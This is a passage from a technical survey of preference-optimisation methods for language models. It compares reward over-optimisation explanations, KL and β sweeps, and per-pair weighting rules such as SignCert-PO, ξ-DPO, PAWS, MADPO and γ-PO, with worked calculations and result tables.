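This is the same as subtracting ε · ‖h − h̄‖ from the size of the advantage. If that amount is 0.3 for every response in a group, an advantage of 2 becomes 1.7, 0.5 becomes 0.2, and 0.1 becomes −0.2. The last one changes sign, which reverses the update, because Ono and colleagues don't stop the weight at zero. They set ε in each batch so that a fixed share of responses has its update reversed. A share of 40% worked best for the model in the next table.

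The experiment used Pythia 1B on Reddit summarisation, with a reward model of the same size trained on about 116,000 pairs. A reward model with 8 billion parameters labelled those pairs and judged the final summaries against human-written ones. The baseline, Dr.GRPO, is GRPO without division by the standard deviation. The figures are averages over three seeds, except for DPO, whose result is reported without a spread.

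| Method | Win rate after training | Best win rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 15.7% | – |
| Dr.GRPO | 21.0% | 55.8% |
| Behaviour-supported training (Dai and colleagues) | 40.4% | – |
| AdvPO, which penalises uncertain rewards | 47.0% | – |
| DPO | 49.2% | 52.3% |
| Weighting by advantage size alone | 54.3% | – |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 62.1% |

Dr.GRPO lost 35 points after its peak, and SignCert-PO lost two. Most of the 39-point gap between them at the end therefore comes from Dr.GRPO's larger decline. If both runs had been stopped at their peaks, the gap would have been about six points. DPO declined far less than Dr.GRPO but peaked lower than either reinforcement learning method. An independent judge from another model family gave lower figures for all the reinforcement learning methods but ranked them in the same order.

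Weighting by advantage size alone, without the distance from h̄, still recovers most of the improvement. Ono and colleagues also found that this distance varied little between strongly and weakly weighted responses. SignCert-PO therefore works mainly by discounting small advantages, which makes the weighting steeper. In the example above, the ratio between the two largest advantages rises from 4 to 8.5. SignCert-PO addresses a different error from the noisy-score example, which is why their recommendations seem opposed. If a score's error has a standard deviation of 1 and nothing else is known, an advantage of 0.2 has the wrong sign 42% of the time and an advantage of 2 only 2% of the time. A bad response with a hugely inflated score is a different problem, which SignCert-PO can detect only if the response's vector is far from the group average.

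An inflated score also distorts the advantages of the other responses in its group. Suppose four responses deserve scores of 1.0, 0.8, 0.2 and 0, and the reward model gives the worst one a 4. The group mean rises from 0.5 to 1.5, and both good responses now have negative advantages. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) points out that shrinking the bad response's advantage afterwards does not correct the others, and instead accounts for each score's reliability when computing the group statistics. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) multiplies each advantage by the signal variance divided by the sum of the signal and noise variances, so a response whose score has an estimated noise variance nine times the signal variance keeps a tenth of its advantage.

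The benefit of SignCert-PO depended on the reward model. At 2.8 billion parameters, it led Dr.GRPO by 72.0% to 63.6%. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, it led by only 91.2% to 89.9%. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, SignCert-PO and Dr.GRPO were level, and the method from Dai and colleagues was well ahead of both. SignCert-PO did not replace the KL penalty, since the gold reward collapsed at β = 0.001 with or without SignCert-PO.

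### How far the preference data can carry a policy

If errors shrink with more data, the amount of preference data should determine how much optimisation is worthwhile. Aouad and colleagues worked out the limit in September 2026, in a model where true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s. Whatever the training method, a policy that drifts at most K nats and learns from M comparisons can gain no more than

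s · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of responses in the dataset that could answer a given prompt. The bound combines two limits. A policy with a drift of K nats can raise its average reward by at most s√(2K), even with perfect knowledge. And M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The labels contain no information about any others, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of the relevant ones, and the expected maximum of n normal draws grows like s√(2 ln n).

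With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, the second limit is 6.4 nats of drift, where the gain is 3.6 standard deviations. Ten times as much data raises these to 8.7 nats and 4.2 standard deviations. Drift beyond the limit adds no gain and exposes the policy to more errors, so the allowed drift should grow as slowly as the limit does.

Their experiments varied M from 600 to 300,000. For each reward model, they drew up to 8,192 responses per test prompt and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached at any n. For the smallest reward model, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99% of the variation in this highest reward, compared with 57% for a straight line in M. A curve in ln M fitted about as well, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form. The pattern held when random noise changed a third of the labels.

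The theory gives a rate of growth but not a usable KL limit. For the 116,000 pairs in the SignCert-PO experiment, the formula allows at most 12 nats even if every response is relevant to every prompt, yet Dr.GRPO's gold reward peaked at a KL divergence of around 100. Much of the drift in reinforcement learning evidently comes from changes that have little to do with reward.

The bound also limits how high true reward can rise, but does not predict that it will fall. The proof that a policy can come close to the bound uses an ideal proxy, equal to the average true reward given all the labels. This proxy shrinks its estimate for any response with little evidence. A policy that optimises it gains as much true reward as proxy reward, on average, so over-optimisation cannot occur. An ordinary reward model does not shrink its estimates this way, as the example of the response that won its only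 comparison shows.

### Telling the two explanations apart

Errors in the scores and gaps in the data overlap, since scores are least reliable where data are scarce, but they lead to different predictions. If gaps are the main cause of the decline in quality, better labels on the same pairs should help little, and keeping the policy close to the rated responses should help a lot. If errors are the main cause, cleaner labels should delay the decline, and quality could fall even among responses that raters have seen.

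Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, came close to testing the first of these. They trained one reward model on clean labels and another with 30% of the labels flipped, then ran PPO against each. The gold score kept rising with the clean model but fell late in training with the noisy one. The resulting policies had win rates of 74.3% with the clean model and 48.7% with the noisy one. Only the labels differed, not the coverage, so the comparison favours the error explanation. But the policy trained with the noisy model also drifted further, and may have reached responses that the data covered less well.

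Other results show that the gold reward can fall without label noise. In the original demonstration by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, the labels always preferred the response with the higher gold score, but the gold reward still fell because the reward model failed to generalise. Dai and colleagues trained reward models with 15% label noise, which lowered the gold reward for every method, but restricting the policy to supported responses still kept the reward from declining during training. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) found that ten more points of noise reduced performance by less than ten points when the noise rate was below 30%, and by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%.

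The error explanation accounts better for the effect of model size. Larger policies over-optimised less in the β sweep, which the theory of underdetermined data does not predict. Ono and colleagues found that a reward model with 1 billion parameters lost accuracy during training much faster than one with 2.8 billion. In DPO the policy is its own reward model, so a larger policy may make smaller errors. Errors can also do harm before training repeats any pair, which is consistent with the early peaks.

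A cleaner test would spend the same labelling budget in two ways, for example on 50,000 pairs with one label each and on 10,000 pairs with five. If each label is wrong 30% of the time, a majority of five is wrong only 16% of the time. Running the full β sweep on both sets would show whether label accuracy or the number of pairs does more to postpone the peak. Another test would confine the policy to a fixed pool of rated responses and lower λ step by step. The policy could then produce no unseen responses, so any fall in true quality would have to come from errors in the scores.

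## Choosing one weight for a whole training run

Gaps in the data and errors in the scores both make a heavy weight risky, but neither explanation predicts the best weight for a particular model and dataset. Developers can find it by training with several weights and comparing the results. Two methods from 2026, ξ-DPO and PAWS, instead calculate a setting from the data.

### Sweeping the weight and the stopping point together

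The best weight depends on how long training lasts, so a sweep has to vary both. This procedure suits DPO and its relatives, and needs only small changes for advantage-weighted methods:

1. Divide the evaluation prompts into a tuning set and a final set. Put some prompts unlike the training data in the final set, along with some tasks that have checkable answers.
2. Train with four or five weights, each about three times the last, such as β = 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3 for DPO. Keep the data, learning rate and batch size the same.
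3. Save checkpoints after about 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of each run. The early ones matter because judged quality can peak in the first quarter.
4. Generate a fresh response to every tuning prompt from each checkpoint. Have a judge compare it with a fixed baseline's response, in both orders to cancel any preference for the first or second position.
5. Estimate each checkpoint's KL divergence by averaging log(π/π_ref) over its own responses.
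6. Plot win rate against KL divergence, with one curve per weight. If the best result comes from the lightest or heaviest weight, widen the range.
7. Retrain the best two or three settings with new random seeds and compare them once on the final set.

Step 5 needs responses sampled from the policy without lowering the temperature, even if the responses given to the judge are sampled at a lower temperature. Averaging the log ratio over held-out chosen responses, as Meng and colleagues did, does not measure drift in the policy's own responses. The estimate is also noisy. If the log ratio has a standard deviation of 10 nats across responses, 500 responses give a standard error of about 0.45 nats.

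In step 7, a developer needs to account for the learning rate schedule. Meng and colleagues lower the rate along a cosine curve during each run, so a checkpoint halfway through a run differs from the final checkpoint of a run planned to be half as long. A developer should either keep the original schedule and stop at the same point, or test the shorter schedule as a new setting.

With five weights, four checkpoints and 500 prompts, the sweep requires five training runs and 10,000 comparisons, or 20,000 judgements if each pair is judged in both orders. The standard error of each win rate is about 2.2 points. If all 20 checkpoints were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest measured win rate would still be about 4 points too high on average. Evaluating the chosen checkpoint on the final set corrects for this, but only if the developer doesn't tune on that set.

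### Comparing weights at equal KL divergence

Suppose a small sweep gave these results, which are invented for illustration.

| Share of run completed | β = 0.2 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 54% win rate at 3 nats | 60% at 8 nats |
| 50% | 58% at 5 nats | 62% at 14 nats |
| 100% | 61% at 8 nats | 57% at 30 nats |

At the end of training, the larger β is ahead by 4 points. But at 8 nats the two are almost level, and the smaller β reaches that point in a quarter of the time. The smaller β has a low final score because it was trained for too long, so a developer who looked only at finished runs would wrongly blame β instead of the length of the run.

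Theory also supports comparing policies at equal KL divergence. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes that the exact solutions to the RLHF objective give the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence. (In that paper β multiplies the reward, so a larger β means a heavier weight.) With exact optimisation, changing the weight only moves the policy along this trade-off curve. If two real policies at the same divergence differ in quality, the weight or the training process has changed something besides the KL divergence.

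A developer still needs to compare settings at equal training time, because a setting that takes four times the computation to reach the same policy is a worse choice. Settings with equal KL divergence can also differ in risk, because a small share of very unusual responses barely changes the divergence.

### What the final check can catch

The final check can change the choice of setting. Meng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SimPO at three learning rates, which also affect how far a run moves the policy. They measured the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and accuracy on GSM8K and MMLU.

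| Learning rate | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SimPO | 26.0% | 78.5% | 61.7% |
| 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8% | 77.9% | 62.6% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6% | 77.0% | 62.3% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 53.7% | 57.4% | 54.9% |

A developer who judged a sweep only on chat would pick the highest learning rate, which lowers the mathematics score by 21 points. The middle rate achieves two-thirds of the gain in chat and lowers the mathematics score by 1.5 points. Gemma-2-9B showed no such trade-off over a similar range of learning rates, so good results on one model don't mean that a developer can skip testing mathematics on another.

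The check is less useful if the judge shares the reward model's biases. Suppose both overrate answers written as lists, and a heavier weight raises the share of such answers from 20% to 60%. If the judge prefers lists 10 percentage points more often than people would, the win rate rises by 4 points without any improvement in the answers. Testing on more prompts won't reveal the problem, because the judge has the same bias on all of them.

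The ablations of Direct Advantage Regression ran this risk by using Qwen2-72B-Instruct as both reward source and judge. He and colleagues found that its scores agreed with human labels on 73% of pairs of helpful responses. GPT-4 agreed on 74%, so switching to it would help only if it makes different mistakes. It is safer to use a judge from another model family for the sweep and people for the last two or three candidates. With 400 human comparisons between two candidates, the standard error of the win rate is 2.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a clear difference but not a small one.

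### Published settings as starting points

In 2024, Meng and colleagues recommended a β of 2.0 to 2.5 and a γ of 0.5 to 1.5 for SimPO, where β is a reward scale. Their own settings varied more widely.

| Starting model | β | γ | Target lead γ/β, nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on UltraChat | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned on UltraChat | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
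| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairs relabelled by a stronger reward model | 10 | 3 | 0.30 |

Two of the first four values of γ are outside the recommended range, and the target lead varies almost sevenfold. The last two rows use the same starting model, yet β is four times as large after relabelling. A sweep for a similar model could reasonably start from these figures but should extend well beyond them.

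For Direct Advantage Regression, He and colleagues advise a larger λ when the data or the reward model is unreliable. They also advise a higher α/λ when the reference policy is already near the desired behaviour, because this keeps the trained policy closer to it. Their ablations did not vary the quality of the data or the rewards, but arithmetic supports the first recommendation. A scoring error of Δr multiplies the odds by exp(Δr/λ), so if typical errors double, λ must also double to keep the distortion the same.

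A value of λ chosen for one reward model does not transfer to another, because its effect depends on the scale of the model's scores. Normalising the scores removes differences in scale, but not the difference between an accurate reward model and a noisy one.

DPO has no external reward scale, but its best β still depends on the data. *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites separate results for pairs whose two responses are close in quality and pairs whose responses differ widely. As β rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the win rate fell from 43% to 33% with the close pairs and rose from 7% to 31% with the widely differing pairs.

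### ξ-DPO: a margin without a reward scale

Fan and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty of tuning SimPO to the interaction between β and γ. If a is the chosen response's average log probability per token minus the rejected response's, the gradient of SimPO's loss with respect to a has magnitude β · σ(γ − βa). The table shows this magnitude at γ = 1.

| Lead a, nats per token | Push at β = 2 | Push at β = 10 |
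|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (wrongly ranked) | 1.76 | 9.98 |
| 0 | 1.46 | 7.31 |
| 0.5 (correctly ranked) | 1.00 | 0.18 |

Raising β strengthens the push on wrongly ranked pairs and nearly removes it from well-separated ones. The first row's push is 1.8 times the last row's at β = 2 and 55 times at β = 10. The same increase in β shrinks the target lead γ/β from 0.5 to 0.1 nats per token, so changing β also changes the effect of γ.

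To show that the best γ depends on the data, Fan and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with SimPO. Lowering γ from 6 to 1 raised the win rate from 3.2% to 49.5% when the responses in each training pair were similar in quality, but barely changed it when they differed greatly. However, β was 2 for the similar pairs and 10 for the others, so the target lead (γ/β) fell from 3 to 0.5 nats per token for the similar pairs and only from 0.6 to 0.1 for the others. This difference could explain much of the contrast in win rates.

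Their method, ξ-DPO, replaces the lead with a ratio. Writing ℓ for a response's average log probability per token,

ratio margin = (ℓ(chosen) − ℓ(rejected)) / |ℓ(chosen) + ℓ(rejected)|

L = [LeakyReLU(ξ − ratio margin)]²

LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small constant, so a pair contributes little to the gradient once its ratio margin exceeds ξ. The ratio margin always lies between −1 and 1. Multiplying both values of ℓ by β scales its numerator and denominator equally, so β cancels. For example, log probabilities of −0.8 and −1.2 give 0.4/2.0 = 0.2, and halving them to −0.4 and −0.6 gives the same result.

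Normalising also changes the weight on each pair. Training treats the denominator as a constant, so it divides the gradient with respect to the lead. The second pair in the example, whose denominator is half as large, gets twice the weight of the first. ξ-DPO therefore gives more weight to pairs of responses that are already likely under the policy.

A developer computes the ratio margin of every training pair under the initial policy and sets ξ to a high percentile of those margins. Fan and colleagues recommend the 95th percentile for "low-gap" data, which they define as pairs labelled by a strong reward model that can separate responses of similar quality. They recommend the 99.9th for "high-gap" data, which is labelled by a weaker model. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

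| Starting model and labels | Percentile | ξ | DPO | SimPO | ξ-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, weaker reward model | 99.9th | 0.90 | 40.2% | 43.8% | 47.1% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, weaker reward model | 99.9th | 0.45 | 20.3% | 30.2% | 33.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, stronger reward model | 95th | 0.35 | 51.9% | 55.6% | 57.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, stronger reward model | 95th | 0.28 | 70.4% | 72.4% | 75.4% |

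ξ-DPO beat SimPO by 2 to 3 points each time. With a standard error of about 1.4 points per win rate, no single gain is decisive, but all four are in the same direction. On a task of writing database queries, where running the query checks the answer, ξ-DPO scored 69.0% and SimPO 68.7%. The main advantage is therefore easier tuning, since the percentile takes only one pass over the data with the initial policy.

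On the low-gap Llama data, using the 99.9th percentile instead of the 95th cut the win rate from 57.5% to 19.2%, below the starting model's 24.0%, and produced repetitive text. On the Mistral data, where the 99.9th worked better, using the 95th lowered the win rate by only 4 points, so the 95th is the safer first guess.

A developer cannot tell from the ratio margins which kind of data they have. The 95th percentile was 0.33 for the high-gap Llama data and 0.35 for the low-gap Llama data, and the high-gap Mistral data had a narrower spread than either. The developer therefore has to rely on the reward model's reputation or try both percentiles.

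The LeakyReLU is also essential. Without it, the loss pulls back pairs that exceed ξ, and the win rate on the low-gap Llama data fell to 21.7%. IPO also corrects overshoot, yet it declined less than DPO in the β sweep. One difference is that every pair starts below its target in IPO, whereas about 5% of pairs start above ξ when ξ is set at the 95th percentile.

ξ-DPO doesn't determine the learning rate or when to stop, and Fan and colleagues used different learning rates for different models. They did not report KL divergence, so the results don't show whether a well-chosen ξ limits drift.

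### PAWS: choosing how many examples carry the update

For methods that weight responses by their advantage, a developer can fix the effective sample size and calculate λ from it. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, did this for simulated robots, using preferences between short segments of behaviour, usually 64 steps long. The method works as follows:

1. Train an advantage model on the preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. A segment's advantage is the sum of the advantages of its steps.
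2. Choose a target effective sample size, such as 10% of the segments.
3. Search for the λ at which the weights exp(A/λ) have that effective sample size.
4. Train the policy to imitate the segments, using those weights.

The search is quick because the effective sample size rises steadily with λ. For advantages of +1, 0 and −1 and a target effective sample size of 2 out of 3, the search gives λ = 1.04. If every advantage doubles, λ doubles too and the weights stay the same, so the scale of the rewards no longer matters.

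For a large dataset with normally distributed advantages, solving the earlier formula for the effective sample size gives

λ = s / √(ln(1/f))

where s is the standard deviation of the advantages and f is the target as a fraction of the data. A target of 10% gives λ = 0.66s, and 30% gives λ = 0.91s. The weighted data then differ from the original data by ½ · ln(1/f) nats, or 1.15 and 0.60 nats respectively. A target effective sample size is thus also a limit on KL divergence for one round of training, although it doesn't limit the total over many rounds.

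Taranovic and colleagues used a target of 10% on ten manipulation tasks, such as opening a door, and 30% on four locomotion tasks. With 500 preferences, PAWS averaged 78% success on the manipulation tasks, compared with 73.5% for the best alternative. With 50 preferences, its lead was only 1 or 2 percentage points.

These results provide little evidence about the rule for choosing λ. Weighting single steps instead of whole segments lowered the average from 78% to between 63% and 67%, so much of PAWS's advantage comes from using segments. Taranovic and colleagues did not compare setting λ through a target effective sample size with tuning it by hand. They also reported each run's peak performance, which leaves out any later decline.

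They varied the target from 5% to 50% on three tasks. The best value was 10% with 500 preferences and considerably higher with only 50 preferences. They suggest that the absolute number of effective examples may transfer better than the percentage, since 10% of 500 preferences is 50 examples but 10% of 50 is only five.

Taranovic and colleagues call language models a natural extension but did not test them, and no later study appears to have done so. In the closest test, *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)*, Mohajer Hamidi, Behdin and colleagues (2026) trained language models on mathematics using responses from an out-of-date copy of the policy. Importance sampling is the usual correction for such responses, but a few huge probability ratios can dominate the update. TETPO raises the ratios to a power between 0 and 1, choosing the largest power that keeps the effective sample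 size for each prompt above a target.

A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with TETPO on responses from a policy 32 steps old averaged 44.4% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 42.3% for the next best method. The search added almost no overhead to training. Solving for an effective sample size is therefore practical with language models, but TETPO controls the correction for old data and does not change the weight on the advantage.

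Applying PAWS's rule to language models would require some changes. With four responses per prompt, the effective sample size for each prompt can't fall below 25%, so a target of 10% makes sense only across a whole batch. If the method clips its weights, the developer should solve for λ using the clipped weights. At Direct Advantage Regression's standard settings, clipping raises the effective sample size from about one response to roughly 47% of the batch, assuming normally distributed advantages and ignoring the reference weight.

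λ may also need recalculating during training. *GeMPO* (2026), a reinforcement learning method for diffusion policies, adjusts its temperature continually because the scale of the estimated values drifts and makes a fixed λ brittle. It raises λ when the weights become more concentrated than a chosen limit and lowers it when they become too even.

Fixing the effective sample size doesn't separate real differences from noise. If every response in a batch is equally good and the scores differ only by random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, a target of 10% sets λ to 0.13 and trains mainly on the responses whose errors raised their scores most. Halving the errors would halve λ and leave each response's weight unchanged. The target therefore has to be higher when the scores are unreliable, and a developer still needs fresh judgements to find out how much higher.

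## Weights set separately for each preference pair

A single weight for the whole run applies equally to every preference pair, whether the rater found the choice obvious or could hardly decide. Since 2024, researchers have proposed rules that set the pair weight, the target margin or β separately for each pair or batch. The rules differ most on near ties. Some give these pairs more weight because the model has most to learn from them, and others give them less because their labels are the most likely to be wrong.

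Both descriptions can fit the same pair. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a true reward margin of 0.5 means that 38% of raters would choose the worse response. The preference is real but small, so a single label is weak evidence of which response is better.

### Two rules applied to the same pairs

MADPO, the method that Rho (2025) proposed in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, strengthens near ties. It trains a separate reward model on the preference data, computes each pair's reward margin g, and multiplies the pair's DPO loss by

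w = σ(c · g) / σ(g) if g > −T, and w = 1 otherwise

c = c_min + (c_max − c_min) / (1 + k · exp(s · (|g| − T))), with k = (c_max − 1) / (1 − c_min)

T is the threshold between near ties and clear cases, and s sets how sharply the rule changes there (τ and λ in the paper). The coefficient c is close to c_max for near ties, exactly 1 at the threshold and close to c_min for very clear cases.

Sun and colleagues do the opposite in γ-PO. They leave the pair weight at 1 and give each pair its own target margin γᵢ, based on the policy's current reward margin mᵢ. The targets minimise

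average of −log σ(mᵢ − γᵢ) + κ · KL(p ‖ uniform), with γᵢ = n · pᵢ · γ₀

where n is the number of pairs, the shares pᵢ add up to one and κ is a regularisation coefficient (τ in the paper). The average target therefore stays at γ₀, and the rule only redistributes it. Setting the derivatives equal across pairs gives

γᵢ = C · γ₀ · exp(−(γ₀/κ) · σ(γᵢ − mᵢ))

with the same constant C for every pair. A larger margin makes the last factor larger, so clear cases get higher targets. In practice the algorithm solves for the targets in 20 quick steps, using a queue of recent margins to supplement the current batch.

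Suppose half the pairs have a margin of 0.5 and half a margin of 5, whether measured by MADPO's reward model or γ-PO's policy. The table uses c_max = 4, c_min = 0, T = 3 and s = 1 for MADPO, and γ₀ = κ = 3 for γ-PO.

| | Near tie, margin 0.5 | Clear case, margin 5 |
|---|---|---|
| MADPO's pair weight | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| γ-PO's target margin | 2.14 | 3.86 |
| Change in push from MADPO, relative to DPO | +34% | −29% |
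| Change in push from γ-PO, relative to a fixed target of 3 | −9% | +104% |

The two rules change the pushes in opposite directions. γ-PO reduces the imbalance between the pairs, but the near tie still gets the stronger push, 0.84 against 0.24, because the logistic factor in the loss gives more weight to pairs with small margins.

### What MADPO does when the reward model disagrees with the label

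If the rater chose the response that the reward model scores lower, the near tie has a margin of −0.5, and MADPO gives it a weight of 0.44. At a margin of −2 the weight is 0.18. MADPO therefore reinforces the reward model's ranking of near ties rather than the raters' labels. If many raters had judged the near tie, the weights would raise the fitted implicit margin from 0.5 to 1.6.

This filtering is probably more important than the amplification, because a contradicted pair can lose nearly all its weight, while no pair can get a weight above 2 (about 1.42 at c_max = 4). But the filter switches off at the threshold, so a label that the reward model contradicts by 3 or more gets full weight. Rho includes this cutoff because the weight would otherwise grow without limit for strongly contradicted pairs.

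The cutoff also limits how much MADPO can damp clear cases. For the pair with a margin of 5, the fitted margin is about 4.65, and damping can never lower a pair's margin by more than ln 2, or 0.69. Rho states that the fitted margin is c · g for every pair, which would be 0.86 here, but this formula ignores the full weight on the reversed label.

The experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 97,712 pairs of Reddit summaries. Gemini 3 Flash compared the resulting policies on 1,000 held-out posts, judging each pair of summaries in both orders. Across five sampling temperatures, MADPO led DPO by 31 to 35 points in net win rate (wins minus losses) and led β-DPO, an earlier adaptive method, by 2 to 11 points.

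An ablation compared models trained with parts of the rule against the untrained starting model. DPO had a net win rate of 42% to 45%, damping alone 48% to 52%, and the near-tie part alone 80% to 83%. The full method tied with the near-tie part, except that it led by 5 points when the model always chose its most likely next token. These results fit the calculation above, in which damping does little. The near-tie part also filters contradicted labels, so the ablation doesn't show that emphasising near ties caused the gain.

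In another test, Rho reversed the labels of 30% of the pairs, choosing only clear cases. With the cutoff, the gradients stayed about as small as DPO's. This shows that training is stable, but the cutoff achieves this by giving the wrong labels the same weight as DPO would. Rho did not report how good the resulting policy was.

### How much γ-PO's targets vary

Sun and colleagues tested γ-PO mainly as an addition to SimPO, on four instruction-tuned models. Under the formula for γᵢ, the largest target can be at most exp(γ₀/κ) times the smallest. It isn't clear whether the γ listed in the paper is the target itself or the ratio of the target to β, which is the setting used in SimPO's public code, so the last column gives results for both.

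| Model | AlpacaEval 2, SimPO → with γ-PO | Arena-Hard, SimPO → with γ-PO | Greatest difference between targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 54.3% → 55.4% | 31.5% → 37.3% | 4% or 49% |
| Mistral-7B | 29.3% → 31.2% | 20.7% → 22.9% | 2% or 4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.9% → 72.0% | 55.3% → 62.0% | 3% or 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.3% → 39.0% | 59.0% → 64.8% | 11% or 172% |

All eight results improved, and Qwen, whose targets could vary most, improved most on AlpacaEval 2. But on either reading, Mistral's targets were almost identical, so redistributing them across pairs can hardly explain its gain. A better average target is a simpler explanation, because the Mistral run used γ = 0.15, below the 0.3 to 1.0 range searched for the SimPO baseline.

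The evidence that γ-PO protects against noise is also weak. If the method works by handling noise, its lead over SimPO should grow as noise increases. Averaged over the benchmark scores, that lead was 2.1 points on the original Mistral data, but 1.4 points when Sun and colleagues reversed a random 10% of the labels and 1.6 points when they reversed 20%.

The formula suggests why lowering the target does little to limit the effect of a wrong label that the policy strongly contradicts. At a margin of −5, lowering the target from 3 to 2 reduces the pair's gradient weight only from 0.9997 to 0.999, so the wrong label still has almost its full effect. A lower target does make a difference for near ties.

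Sun and colleagues also describe γ-PO as label smoothing that adapts to each pair, with more smoothing for ambiguous pairs. In their formula, the smoothing rate has the same sign as γᵢ − γ₀ whenever the margin is positive. An ambiguous pair with a small positive margin and a lowered target (γᵢ < γ₀) therefore gets a negative rate, which is the opposite of smoothing.

### Earlier rules based on the policy's progress

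β-DPO (2024) adjusts β for a whole batch instead of a single pair:

β_batch = β₀ · (1 + α · (average margin − threshold))

β-DPO gives batches with larger margins a larger β, which makes the update more conservative. This follows the finding, mentioned with ξ-DPO, that a small β suits close pairs and a large β suits clear ones. β-DPO also samples pairs from each batch, favouring those with margins near a running average. Two problems are that a batch can contain both close and clear pairs, and that β can become negative, which reverses the update. At α = 0.6, β becomes negative when the batch's average margin is more than 1.67 below the threshold.

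AlphaDPO, from the same year, keeps SimPO's loss but makes the target margin depend on the reference policy. The target is γ + α · M, where M measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy towards the chosen response, standardised across pairs. Pairs on which the policy has moved further than average get a higher target, so AlphaDPO, like γ-PO, prolongs training on pairs that the policy is already learning well.

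ε-DPO (2025) sets β for each pair by testing small changes. It combines the outputs of the policy and the reference policy to estimate how the model would rank the pair if training had used a slightly smaller or larger β. If the preference for the chosen response grows steadily as β falls, the pair gets the smaller β. If it grows as β rises, the pair gets the larger one, and otherwise β stays the same. The test needs no extra training and no separate reward model, but it trusts the label, because it favours whichever β makes the policy agree with it.

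### Should misranked pairs get more weight?

A misranked pair is one where the policy prefers the rejected response. Deng, Feng and Lei (2025) argue in *AMaPO* that DPO often updates the policy too weakly on these pairs and too strongly on pairs the policy already ranks correctly, because DPO's implicit reward is relative to the reference policy.

In the earlier IPO example, the reference policy favours the rejected response by 8 nats and the trained policy still favours it by 3. With DPO at β = 0.1, that pair has an implicit margin of +0.5 and a push of 0.38, although the trained policy ranks it incorrectly. In a second pair, the reference policy favours the chosen response by 8 nats and the trained policy favours it by 3. The trained policy ranks this pair correctly, but the implicit margin is −0.5 and the push is 0.62.

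AMaPO starts from SimPO's loss and replaces the fixed target margin with a separate one for each pair. Misranked pairs get a large target, after standardisation and exponential scaling, and correctly ranked pairs get a target of zero. This shifts training towards the pairs the policy gets wrong. Deng and colleagues report better ranking accuracy and better results on instruction-following and reasoning benchmarks than earlier methods. The ranking accuracy is weak evidence of quality, because it can rise while the win rate falls, as it did in the SimPO sweep.

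*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) supports the opposite conclusion. It measures a pair's difficulty by its loss under models trained on other pairs, and finds that models learn the pairs in a similar order across training runs. Training on the most difficult pairs made alignment worse across four models and two datasets. Leaving those pairs out raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 9% to 16% over ordinary DPO. Larger models could benefit from more difficult pairs than smaller models could.

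The two results can be compatible, because a pair can be misranked for different reasons. Early in training, the model may not have learned the pair yet, and extra weight helps it learn faster. If a model trained on thousands of similar pairs still gets it wrong, the label may be wrong or the model may be unable to learn the distinction. Extra weight then pushes the model to memorise the pair, which also changes its behaviour on other prompts. AMaPO's target depends on the current ranking, which does not distinguish these cases.

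### A noise scale for each prompt

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, adjust for prompts instead of individual labels. Their loss in September 2026 was

L = −log σ((m − γ) / q(x))

Here m is the implicit reward margin, and γ is 1, 2 or 3 depending on how strongly raters preferred the chosen response. The scale q(x), between 0.5 and 2, is meant to be larger for prompts on which preferences are less certain. It leaves the target for m at γ but changes how sharply the loss responds when m misses that target.

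| Push on the pair | q = 0.5 | q = 1 | q = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin 2 below the target | 1.96 | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| Margin 2 above the target | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

A large q mainly weakens the training signal from pairs that fall short, whereas AMaPO emphasises those pairs. However, q applies to a whole prompt.

The method estimates q before the main training. It divides the prompts into five groups and trains five pilot policies, each on four of the groups. Each pilot computes implicit margins for the group left out of its training. A small network learns to predict q from a representation of the prompt, using the same loss plus a penalty that keeps q near 1. q tends to be larger for kinds of prompt on which the pilots fall short of the targets.

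Khorasani and colleagues acknowledge that q does not isolate disagreement between raters. A prompt can also have a large q because the task is hard or the pilots are poor. In HelpSteer3, the main dataset, 97% of prompts have only one pair of responses, so the method has to pool information across similar prompts.

The best version also divides each response's log ratio by its length. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a reward model rated this version's responses above DPO's in 68.0% of comparisons on the 400 prompts used to choose the version, and in 65.3% on 800 others. The table separates the effect of q from those of the targets and length normalisation.

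| Win rate against DPO, 800 prompts | q fixed at 1 | Learned q |
|---|---|---|
| Without length normalisation | 54.8% | 55.8% |
| With length normalisation | 56.6% | 65.3% |

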